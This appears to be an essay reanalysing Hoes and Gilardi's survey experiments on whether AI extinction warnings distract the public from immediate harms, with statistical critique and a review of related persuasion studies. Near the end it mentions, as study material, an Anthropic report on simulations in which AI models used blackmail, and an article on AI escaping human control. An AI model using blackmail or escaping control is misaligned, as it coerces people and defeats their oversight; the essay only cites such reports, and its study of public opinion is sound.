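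Capability, likelihood and impact, each measured for existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, make up nine of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured. The other ten were:

- belief in conspiracies
- belief in falsehoods that have nothing to do with AI
- the importance of other societal issues
- support for a petition for responsible AI development
- signing a petition
- a ranking by impact
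- a ranking by likelihood
- support for AI governance and policies
- the perceived power of AI
- feelings toward AI

The first six were part of Study 1, and the last four joined them in Study 2.

Several of these measures are directly relevant to the arguments about distraction. The question about other societal issues could show whether extinction headlines make problems outside AI seem less important, as Richards and colleagues fear. The questions about AI's power and about policy could test the charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies. Signing a petition is closer to action than giving a rating. The rankings are the most relevant to the idea of a trade-off, because they require participants to choose.

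In the article, however, Hoes and Gilardi give numerical effects for only four of the 19 outcomes: AI's capability to cause existential risks, its capability to cause immediate harms, and the likelihood and impact of immediate harms. They focused on the three measures that Study 3 brought together, and deposited the data and code for all their analyses in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can examine the rest. This is understandable in a short article, but it means that the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only rating scales, which don't force respondents to choose between existential risks and immediate harms.

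The article also gives effects for only one of the three sets of headlines, the one about existential risk. A chart shows the average ratings of all four groups in Study 3, but Hoes and Gilardi do not give a figure for how much headlines about immediate harms changed beliefs about extinction. The *Noema* essayists predict that attention to immediate harms does not reduce attention to extinction, while some people who fear extinction complain that it does. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, has accused "modern small issues" of derailing efforts to prevent it. The essay itself argues that, in American politics, campaigns about AI ethics have turned officials against the word "safety" and so made them less willing to listen to warnings about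 extinction.

### Extinction seems less likely, but not more significant

Participants in Study 3 rated existential risks well below immediate harms, and also below AI's benefits, on capability and likelihood. They rated the three categories about equally on impact, the third measure. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about its existential risks, and that they hold a balanced view of immediate harms and benefits. Biases, misinformation and job losses were among the risks that participants considered most pressing, even when they had just read about existential threats.

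Participants were almost bound to rate extinction as less likely than present harms, because they were asked what would happen within ten years and AI-made misinformation was already happening. Even someone who expected AI to destroy humanity in 2050 should have given extinction a low rating. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes a similar point, that the ratings show people consider extinction less likely, not that they are less concerned about it. It calls it "totally fair" to rate extinction as less likely than immediate harms that are certain to occur.

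The rating for impact is stranger. Participants had to assume that the outcome had occurred, so doubts about its probability should have made no difference, yet they rated the end of humanity about as significant as biased decisions or lost jobs. This probably reflects how people judge extreme outcomes and use rating scales. It also complicates the claim that people are more "concerned" about immediate harms. If concern includes both likelihood and impact, immediate harms rated higher only on likelihood.

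These opinions also date from June 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then, so people may well rank its dangers differently now. The date seems less likely to affect whether reading about one danger changes beliefs about another, although people who have since heard many more warnings might respond less to five new headlines.

### What the extinction headlines changed

The table lists every effect that Hoes and Gilardi published for the extinction headlines. Because the scales differ, it also shows each effect as a share of its scale's full range. A p-value of 0.00 is rounded and means less than 0.005.

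| Belief | Study and scale | β | Share of scale | Raw p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +7.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +6.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +3.4% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +4.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | +3.0% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
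| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | +1.6% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +4.0% | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | +0.8% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | +1.2% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The first three rows show that the headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so inattention alone can't explain the small changes further down the table. The effect is modest. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one participant in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. The effect also looks weaker on the ten-point scale, where it is not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but that estimate is so imprecise that the difference between the scales could be due to chance.

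The remaining seven rows cover immediate harms, for which the distraction hypothesis predicts negative estimates. Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only one that is statistically significant after adjustment is an increase of 0.18 in Study 1. In that study, a warning about extinction raised the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harms by about two thirds as much as it raised the perceived capability to cause existential ones. In Study 3, which used the same scale, the proportion was about half.

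This is some evidence that worries about AI reinforce each other, but not much. The significant result comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust, and the larger Study 3 produced a smaller effect with an adjusted p-value of 0.22. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes a stronger claim, that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms did. The increase was clear only in Study 1. The comparison between the two sets of headlines relies on average ratings, with no published estimate of how much the groups differ.

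A critic could also find slight support in the capability rows. Beliefs about existential risks rose by more than beliefs about immediate harms, narrowing the gap between them by 0.10 points in Study 1 and by 0.13 on the five-point scale in Study 3. If a smaller rise in beliefs about immediate harms counts as distraction, there may have been a little of it, but most critics of extinction talk complain of a larger effect.

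### The fall in perceived impact in Study 2

In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, which does look like distraction. As a share of the scale, this is the largest effect on immediate harms in the table, but its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi call it a trend toward decreased impact.

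Contrast with the end of humanity could explain the fall in perceived impact without making immediate harms seem less likely. In fact, the same study found that their perceived likelihood rose by 0.36, though with weaker statistical support. With both changes, a hypothetical participant who would otherwise have rated an immediate harm 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact would rate it 7.36 and 6.58. Multiplying likelihood by impact, as a crude measure of overall concern, gives 48.4 instead of 49. Ratings aren't probabilities, so this calculation proves little, but it shows how a warning could change what people think about a harm while leaving their overall concern about the same.

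How seriously should we take a p-value of 0.051? Nothing important happens between 0.049 and 0.051, so it matters more where the number comes from. Hoes and Gilardi cannot have used the crudest adjustment, because multiplying by the 24 hypotheses of Study 3 would turn 0.27 into more than 1. Their figures fit a milder and very common procedure, the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its place in the order:

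$$p_{\text{adjusted}} \approx p \times \frac{\text{number of tests}}{\text{rank}}$$

(A final step keeps the adjusted values in the same order as the raw ones.) In Study 3, for example, a raw p-value of 0.45, ranked sixteenth of 24, becomes about 0.67, the published figure.

If Hoes and Gilardi applied this method to all 27 hypotheses of Study 2 together, the unadjusted p-value for the fall in perceived impact would have been roughly 0.051 ÷ 27, or 0.002, the smallest in the study. The result would then have missed significance only because the adjustment also covered 26 other hypotheses. A critic could fairly object that the other hypotheses are irrelevant, since the distraction hypothesis was preregistered and the table contains just two tests of it from Study 2, one for likelihood and one for impact. Even the crudest adjustment for two tests would leave a p-value of about 0.004.

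So the adjustment isn't a strong reason to dismiss the fall, but Study 3 provides a better one. Its participants answered the same question about impact on the same scale, but the sample was larger and every participant rated every statement. The estimate was +0.11, with a raw p-value of 0.45. If reading about extinction really did make people play down immediate harms in general, the fall should have shown up again.

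It is less clear why the two studies disagree. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.15 points for each estimate. The estimates differ by 0.53 points, and a gap that wide would appear in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies if the true effect were the same in both. Chance is still a plausible explanation, because the fall attracts notice for being the most extreme of many results, and such results tend to shrink in replications.

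The studies also differed in two ways that might have affected their results. Half the participants in Study 2 lived in the United Kingdom, while none in Study 3 did, and British readers may have reacted differently. People may also respond differently when they rate a single statement rather than a full list, because the contrast between one statement about extinction and one about, say, biased software could be less noticeable in a longer questionnaire. Analysing the American half of Study 2 separately would be an easy way to check the first explanation. Checking the second would require a new experiment that randomly assigns people to rate one statement or all of them.

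### How Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion

Hoes and Gilardi word their findings most carefully at the end of the results, where they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" that existential risk narratives systematically distract from prioritising immediate harms. They acknowledge that some results suggest participants saw the impact of those harms as smaller, while others show no significant effect or that participants tended to see the harms as more likely.

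Elsewhere they are less cautious. The title says that the narratives "do not distract", and the discussion section says that exposure to them "does not reduce concern for immediate harms". Only the sentence about consistent evidence fits the table, because it allows for the result from Study 2. They also suggest that worries about alarmist coverage of existential threats "may be exaggerated", which is a fair inference if the worry is about what readers come to believe.

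The two researchers and their university make claims of different strength in their statements to the press. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". "Automatically" leaves open the possibility of a trade-off under some conditions. The university's text makes a stronger claim, presenting the study as the first to deliver systematic data showing that awareness of present threats persists when people meet apocalyptic warnings. Gilardi recommends, based on the study, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments make that advice easier to follow but can't establish it, because whether a society should discuss both dangers depends on how serious each one is, as well as on how headlines affect people's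 opinions.

There is little sign that the researchers hoped to vindicate the extinction warnings. When Hoes announced the findings online, she called the subject of those warnings "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to the phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals would have run against her result. The essay also praises Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, for publicly changing his mind in response to the findings.

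Later researchers have mostly interpreted the results narrowly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, takes the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. The reader who brought up Yudkowsky's complaint suggests that the result may hold for people who know AI's dangers only superficially, but that people firmly in one camp often dismiss the other camp's concerns. Hoes and Gilardi recruited ordinary Prolific users and showed them five headlines, so their experiments provide little evidence about people who have spent years arguing over which danger matters more.

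## How much the absence of a trade-off proves

Hoes and Gilardi state in the title of their article that extinction narratives do not distract from AI's immediate harms. The experiments support that claim only if they could have detected any distraction big enough to matter, and the published numbers allow a rough check.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if the headlines had no effect. But they might be just as unsurprising if the headlines had a small one, so a significance test can't separate the two possibilities. Psychologists often overlook this. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect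 did not exist.

In medicine, the same mistake can hurt people. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) gives the example of a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. For one group of patients, the researchers reported no increase in fatal bleeding or bleeding inside the skull. Their best estimate was a 14% lower rate among patients taking the drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 60% lower to 87% higher. The trial had too little information about this kind of bleeding to rule out a large increase.

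An equivalence test is the standard way to argue that an effect is negligible. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before they see the data. They then test two hypotheses: that the true effect is a rise at least that large, and that it is a fall at least that large. If they can reject both, any real effect is probably too small to matter.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the example of a small study which had found that people exposed to organic food made much harsher moral judgments. In a replication with 184 participants, the two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The replicators set their limit at 0.384 points, an effect that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting. Tests rejected differences at least that large in either direction (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004). With fewer participants, the same averages could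 have been compatible with both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, which Lakens calls an undetermined result.

Choosing the limit takes judgment. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest asking, among other things, how small a difference could be and still support the theory. They want researchers to state their limits prominently and defend them. Hoes and Gilardi don't report an equivalence test in their article or specify how large a fall in concern would count as distraction.

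### What Study 3 can rule out

The article's chart shows confidence intervals for each group's average ratings, but the article gives no standard errors or confidence intervals for the effects of the headlines. The calculations that follow use approximate ones derived from the effects and their p-values, so they are reconstructions, not Hoes and Gilardi's own results.

In Study 3, the extinction headlines changed the perceived impact of immediate harms by +0.11 points on the ten-point scale, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. The medical research network Cochrane explains the method in its handbook for reviewers. A two-sided p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies 0.755 standard errors from zero, so

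$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.146$$

and the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } 0.40$$

A shortcut formula in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* (2011) gives almost the same standard error, 0.143.

Only a fall in ratings would support the distraction hypothesis, so a one-sided version of the equivalence test is enough. At the usual 5% level, Study 3 rules out falls of more than about 0.13 points in perceived impact, 0.14 in likelihood and 0.07 in capability, all on ten-point scales. The average rating would fall by 0.14 if one reader in seven lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs.

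The replicators in Lakens's example set their limit at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For Study 2, which found a fall in perceived impact, that limit is a fall of about 0.22 points. If the true effect were a fall of that size, a result as high as Study 3's would occur only about 1% of the time, so Study 3 passes this test.

Another method is to compare two specific hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one predicts the data than the other. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes this method and cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. Study 3's result for impact is several hundred times as likely if the headlines have no effect as it is if they cause the fall of 0.42 points found in Study 2. But it is only about twice as likely if they have no effect as it is if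 they cause a fall of 0.1. Study 3 is therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect, but very weak evidence against a tiny one.

### Combining it with Study 2

If Study 3 were the only experiment, "do not distract" would reasonably summarize how five headlines affect these ratings. Study 2 makes that summary harder to defend, because chance does not readily explain the gap between its fall of 0.42 points and Study 3's result. The p-value for that fall implies a standard error of at most about 0.15.

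The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error:

$$\frac{-0.42/0.15^2 + 0.11/0.146^2}{1/0.15^2 + 1/0.146^2} \approx -0.15$$

| Change in perceived impact of immediate harms | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Study 3 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 |
| Both, assuming one true effect | −0.15 | −0.35 to 0.06 |
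| Both, allowing the true effect to differ between studies | −0.15 | −0.67 to 0.37 |

The estimate in the third row is based on the assumption that both studies measured the same effect, which is doubtful given the gap between their results. The estimate in the last row doesn't depend on that assumption, but its interval is so wide that it includes both a substantial fall and a substantial rise. Two studies are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies.

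The exact figures depend on Study 2's standard error, which its adjusted p-value suggests was no smaller than about 0.135. At that value, the pooled estimate becomes −0.18 and the interval in the third row becomes −0.37 to 0.02, which only just includes zero. Study 3's standard error is unexpectedly about the same as Study 2's. It should have been clearly smaller, because Study 3 had 60% more participants and everyone rated every statement. The two analyses may have used different statistical models. The replication files in the Harvard Dataverse could settle both points.

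Likelihood, the other measure that Studies 2 and 3 share, moved in the opposite direction. The pooled estimate is a rise of about 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38. The best guess from both studies is therefore that extinction headlines make readers see immediate harms as slightly less significant and slightly more likely, though neither change is distinguishable from zero. The estimated fall in significance is consistent with the worry that extinction makes other harms look trivial, but the likelihood estimate doesn't support the claim that people stop believing in those harms.

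### Could the experiments have missed a distraction?

One criticism concerns the adjustment for multiple tests, which protects against false discoveries by making every effect harder to establish. This guards against wishful thinking when researchers hope to show that an effect exists, but it also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, guidance for authors at a dental research journal, recommends naming one primary outcome in advance. If the researchers had done this for the distraction hypothesis, they would not have had to adjust its test alongside dozens of others.

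However, Hoes and Gilardi also publish the unadjusted p-values, which don't support the critics. Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, four fall below 0.05 without adjustment, and three of those four are rises. The adjustment therefore hid more evidence of mutual reinforcement than of distraction. Schmidt, who is generally sceptical of such adjustments, recommends checking whether results are consistent and replicate, and the fall in perceived impact does badly on both tests.

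A more serious objection is that the headlines may have been too weak. In Study 3, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks by only 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. If beliefs about extinction hardly change, they can't reduce concern about present harms by much, even if the mechanism that critics describe is real.

For perceived capability, the data count against a trade-off in which immediate harms lose even half a point, let alone a full point, for each point existential risks gain. AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks rose by 0.31, so a half-point trade-off would have lowered its perceived capability to cause immediate harms by about 0.16. Instead, that rating rose by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.13. A result that high would appear only about 1% of the time if the true effect were a fall of 0.16. However, this calculation takes the 0.31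 at face value, and the confidence interval for that figure runs from almost nothing to about 0.6.

The article doesn't give the effect of extinction headlines on the perceived likelihood or impact of extinction itself, so this calculation can't be done for those two measures. If the headlines didn't change those beliefs, the stable ratings of immediate harms show only that an ineffective message didn't make those harms seem less likely or less serious.

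The choice of measures also matters. In the University of Zurich's press release, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but the three main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact. A respondent could still rate biased hiring software 8 out of 10 on all three while moving it from first to fourth on a list of problems the government should address. That is the kind of distraction most critics care about, and it would not show up in any of the published estimates. Beliefs are still a sensible place to start, since someone who stopped believing in a harm would probably stop caring about it. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, so they may already have some of the data needed to test for this.

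The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group also cannot distinguish the effect of reading about AI from the effect of the extinction theme. Suppose that reading anything about AI raises ratings of immediate harms by 0.3 points, because it brings AI's failures to mind, while the extinction theme lowers them by 0.2. The extinction group would then score 0.1 points above the control group, close to what Study 3 found, even though the extinction theme had reduced concern about immediate harms. A control group that read neutral articles about AI would have separated the two effects. Comparing the extinction group with the people who read about AI's benefits is an imperfect substitute, since good news about AI may itself make the harms seem smaller.

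A control group that reads nothing is still the right comparison for an organisation deciding whether to publish an extra warning, because the alternative is to publish nothing. To help an editor who has room for only one article choose between extinction and biased software, researchers would instead have to compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms.

Critics can also object that five headlines are a poor model of years of news coverage. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show whether repeated warnings slowly change what people think about. Studies of longer exposure don't necessarily help. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for instance, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about AI extinction, but they asked about extinction and its priority.

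If the effect of a headline fades with time, a questionnaire given straight afterwards is the most likely to detect any distraction from present harms. Finding none is evidence against the idea that one warning displaces other concerns, but not against the idea that many warnings do so gradually.

By February 2024, the participants had also been exposed to prominent extinction warnings for most of a year. If those warnings had reduced concern about immediate harms in 2023, concern would have fallen in the control group as much as in the others, and comparing the groups could not reveal the drop. The experiments estimate the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. Participants still rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood after that year, which is somewhat reassuring, but without answers to the same questions from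 2022, we cannot know whether the ratings had fallen.

The use of Prolific participants seems less important. Experienced survey-takers may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Here that would most obviously exaggerate the effect of extinction headlines on beliefs about extinction. It would hide a fall in concern about present harms only if participants deliberately kept those ratings steady, perhaps to look consistent.

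Finally, an average can hide opposite reactions. If extinction warnings distracted two readers in ten, who rated immediate harms one point lower, and alarmed three in ten, who rated them one point higher, the average would rise by 0.1. Such a split would usually make ratings vary more in the extinction group than in the control group, so comparing that variation would be a first check. The published results show no sign of such a split, but they don't rule it out.

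### Overstatements on both sides

Some people who welcomed the study claim that extinction headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms. The evidence for a small increase is stronger than the adjusted p-values suggest. Hoes and Gilardi reported the five-point capability ratings from Studies 1 and 3 separately, and only the Study 1 result remained significant after adjustment. Pooling the two gives a rise of roughly 0.15 points, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.22.

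The data suggest that people are slightly more willing to believe AI can do other kinds of damage after reading about extinction, but they don't show that people become more concerned about it. The five-point question combines whether AI could cause a harm with whether it will, and reading about any aspect of AI might raise the answer. The pooled estimate for impact is negative.

Only a change in concern relative to the control group is evidence about distraction, so treating the ranking of the two kinds of risk as a test of it is another common mistake. The university's headline says that current AI risks are more alarming than apocalyptic scenarios, and the press release stresses that people remained much more concerned about present problems even after reading about existential threats. Suppose extinction headlines cut average concern about biased software from 9 to 7 and raised concern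 about extinction from 3 to 4. Biased software would still rank far higher, even though the headlines had sharply reduced concern about it.

Narayanan's admission that he had been wrong about the distraction argument also supports the study less than it may appear to. He wrote that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and not because of the paper.

Critics of extinction warnings can overreach too, by quoting only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. That is the one negative estimate out of seven, and the same study found a rise in perceived likelihood. It would be equally wrong to dismiss the experiments because they can't prove that the effect is exactly zero. No experiment can prove that, and these ones do make a large, immediate drop in belief look unlikely. The results could easily have supported the distraction hypothesis, because participants rated immediate harms fairly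 high to begin with, which left plenty of room for the ratings to fall.

### Do headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction?

The main result does not rule out the reverse effect. Even if extinction warnings leave concern about bias unchanged, stories about bias could make extinction seem like a fantasy. The two effects could also be equally small.

Hoes and Gilardi published no estimate of this reverse effect, but their archived data could be used to test it. One group read only about immediate harms, and participants in every group rated existential risks. A researcher could compare the immediate-harms group's ratings with the control group's, using the same kind of regression that produced the published results.

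If the test's standard errors were also close to 0.15, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.4 points and a much lower chance of detecting one half that size. Existential risks also started with lower ratings for capability and likelihood, so those ratings have less room to fall. Someone who already rates the likelihood of extinction at 1, the lowest rating, can't lower it after reading dismissive headlines.

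The group that read about immediate harms could also provide a standard, which the main test lacks, for judging how large a fall in concern would matter. If those headlines raise the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.3 points, a fall of 0.3 after extinction headlines would cancel the effect of reading five articles on the subject, and most critics would reasonably call that distraction. If they raise it by only 0.05, a fall of 0.15 would be three times as large as the effect of direct coverage.

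## Other experiments that expose people to warnings about AI

The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used changed beliefs about extinction only slightly. Other researchers have given people stronger material, from a full article to an hour-long public event. Most asked only about catastrophe or about AI in general, so their results can't show whether concern about immediate harms fell. These studies still help show how much a warning can change people's views and whether it makes them more supportive of regulating AI, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments left open.

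### From one sentence to an hour of argument

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,936 US adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group instead read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and a fourth read both sentences.

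The warning had little effect on support for AI. On an index from 0 to 4, people who read it averaged 2.41 and the control group 2.50, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding pictures seemed to strengthen the messages' effects. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning next to images of the villainous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the hopeful sentence next to images of Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Bingaman and colleagues asked about developing, funding and banning AI, not about particular harms. Their warning also mentions disrupted lives, so it isn't only about extinction.

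Reading a full article has a larger effect. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student named Johanna ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One article was frightening throughout, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as the control.

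Participants rated AI's existential risk on a scale from 1 to 7. The frightening article raised ratings the most and the hopeful one the least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Each of the three articles raised support significantly above the control group's level, and the frightening one raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. If extinction warnings protected AI companies from regulation, we would expect support to fall. The result isn't quite conclusive, because the question about an agency doesn't separate products already on sale from future systems, and someone could want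 strict rules for a superintelligence without caring much about today's hiring software.

Johanna thinks the articles raised perceptions of risk mainly by causing fear. That is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned which article people read, not how afraid they felt, and it used only one article for each tone, so some other difference in the writing could be responsible. Johanna also asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. None of the reported outcomes measures concern about immediate harms.

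Weaker designs can easily produce more impressive numbers. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then say how the text had affected them. They spent about three minutes on it. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

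Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. The study had no control group, and participants judged how much their own views had changed just after reading a text obviously intended to change them, so most could probably guess which answer the researcher hoped for. Wilson writes that the results "confirm" how easily outreach can influence people, but they are better seen as a reason to run a larger experiment with a control group. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern), although a story about a gradual loss of control scored highest.

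Wilson didn't ask about immediate harms either. One of the texts mentions bias, cyberattacks and misinformation, and describes catastrophe as "a series of incremental harms that worsen over time", much as Kasirzadeh does. If Wilson had found that this text made people more worried about misinformation, that would have been little evidence about the effect of warnings that mention only extinction.

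The longest exposure was the Harvard event of 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event.

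Before Soares spoke, the audience already rated the risk unusually high. The median attendee put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median AI researcher in an earlier survey, answering a similar question without that assumption, said 5 percent. Afterwards, the attendees' median was between 60 and 80 percent. Their average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

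Most of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The event had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. But if warnings mostly affect newcomers, the Zurich experiments may have come too late to measure the full effect of the first warnings, including any distraction from present harms.

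Kestin and Soares didn't ask about immediate harms. They did ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. The question repeats the wording of the extinction statement, which puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving anything else a lower priority.

Experts also changed little in a survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a randomly assigned reading. The readings were:

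- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell sets out the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article on AI misuse that doesn't mention extinction, included as a baseline

Concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that the readings changed little because experts have settled world views, some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The survey shows that these beliefs go together, but a simpler explanation is that the groups were very small. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. Individual ratings typically lay about 1.2 points from the average, so a comparison of two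 groups' final ratings would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one point or more on the five-point scale. Using the earlier ratings as well would make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect.

None of the nine statements is about immediate harms, but some participants brought them up when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said people wrongly expect the danger to come from rogue AI and overlook structural harms that accumulate slowly, such as fake news and growing inequality. These experts already saw the two concerns as competing accounts of the real danger, and reading five headlines would probably not change that.

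### Warnings about everyday harms

A few researchers have tested warnings about the harms AI does now. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans for an experiment published in Science Communication the next year. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, which covered surveillance, lost jobs, errors and students who never learn to write, among others, but not extinction. Others read a similar article on AI's benefits, and the control group read only a definition of AI.

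Participants then rated how future AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and people's quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, or about 13% of the scale. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

The experiment can't test the distraction hypothesis because nobody read about extinction. It does give a rough estimate of how much a direct warning about everyday harms changes people's views, a question Hoes and Gilardi's article leaves open. The fall in perceived impact in their Study 2 was 4.7% of the scale, about a third of the effect in this experiment, and a loss of that size would be worth worrying about. Study 3 leaves room for a fall of up to about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale for the same measure, which is about a tenth of the effect in this experiment.

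I wouldn't want anyone to lean on those fractions.

 

The questions were different, and an article is a stronger treatment than five headlines. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't do the same in the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups may no longer be strictly comparable.

Several larger studies also cover only one kind of concern each. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on tests with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023, and every message tested was about AI and bias. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans that AI was either good or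 bad for the environment, and the positive message reduced support for regulation. Together these studies had about twice as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments, but none of them compares extinction with immediate harms. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the Zurich experiments so far.

### A 2026 experiment on losing control and losing work

The closest thing to a newer test is a side result in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks" or "decides", changes what readers believe about it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they added a group that read what they called the Doomsday packet.

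The packet was much stronger than a few headlines. It contained seven to eight pages from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models used blackmail. Hou and colleagues excluded participants who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 97 people in the Doomsday group. Another 718 read neutral articles of similar length about language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's.

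These neutral readers are the kind of control group the Zurich experiments lacked. Hou and colleagues analysed only the change within the Doomsday group, but they published the averages for every group, so we can compare the groups.

| Belief | Change after Doomsday packet | Change after the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
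| Safety testing works (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
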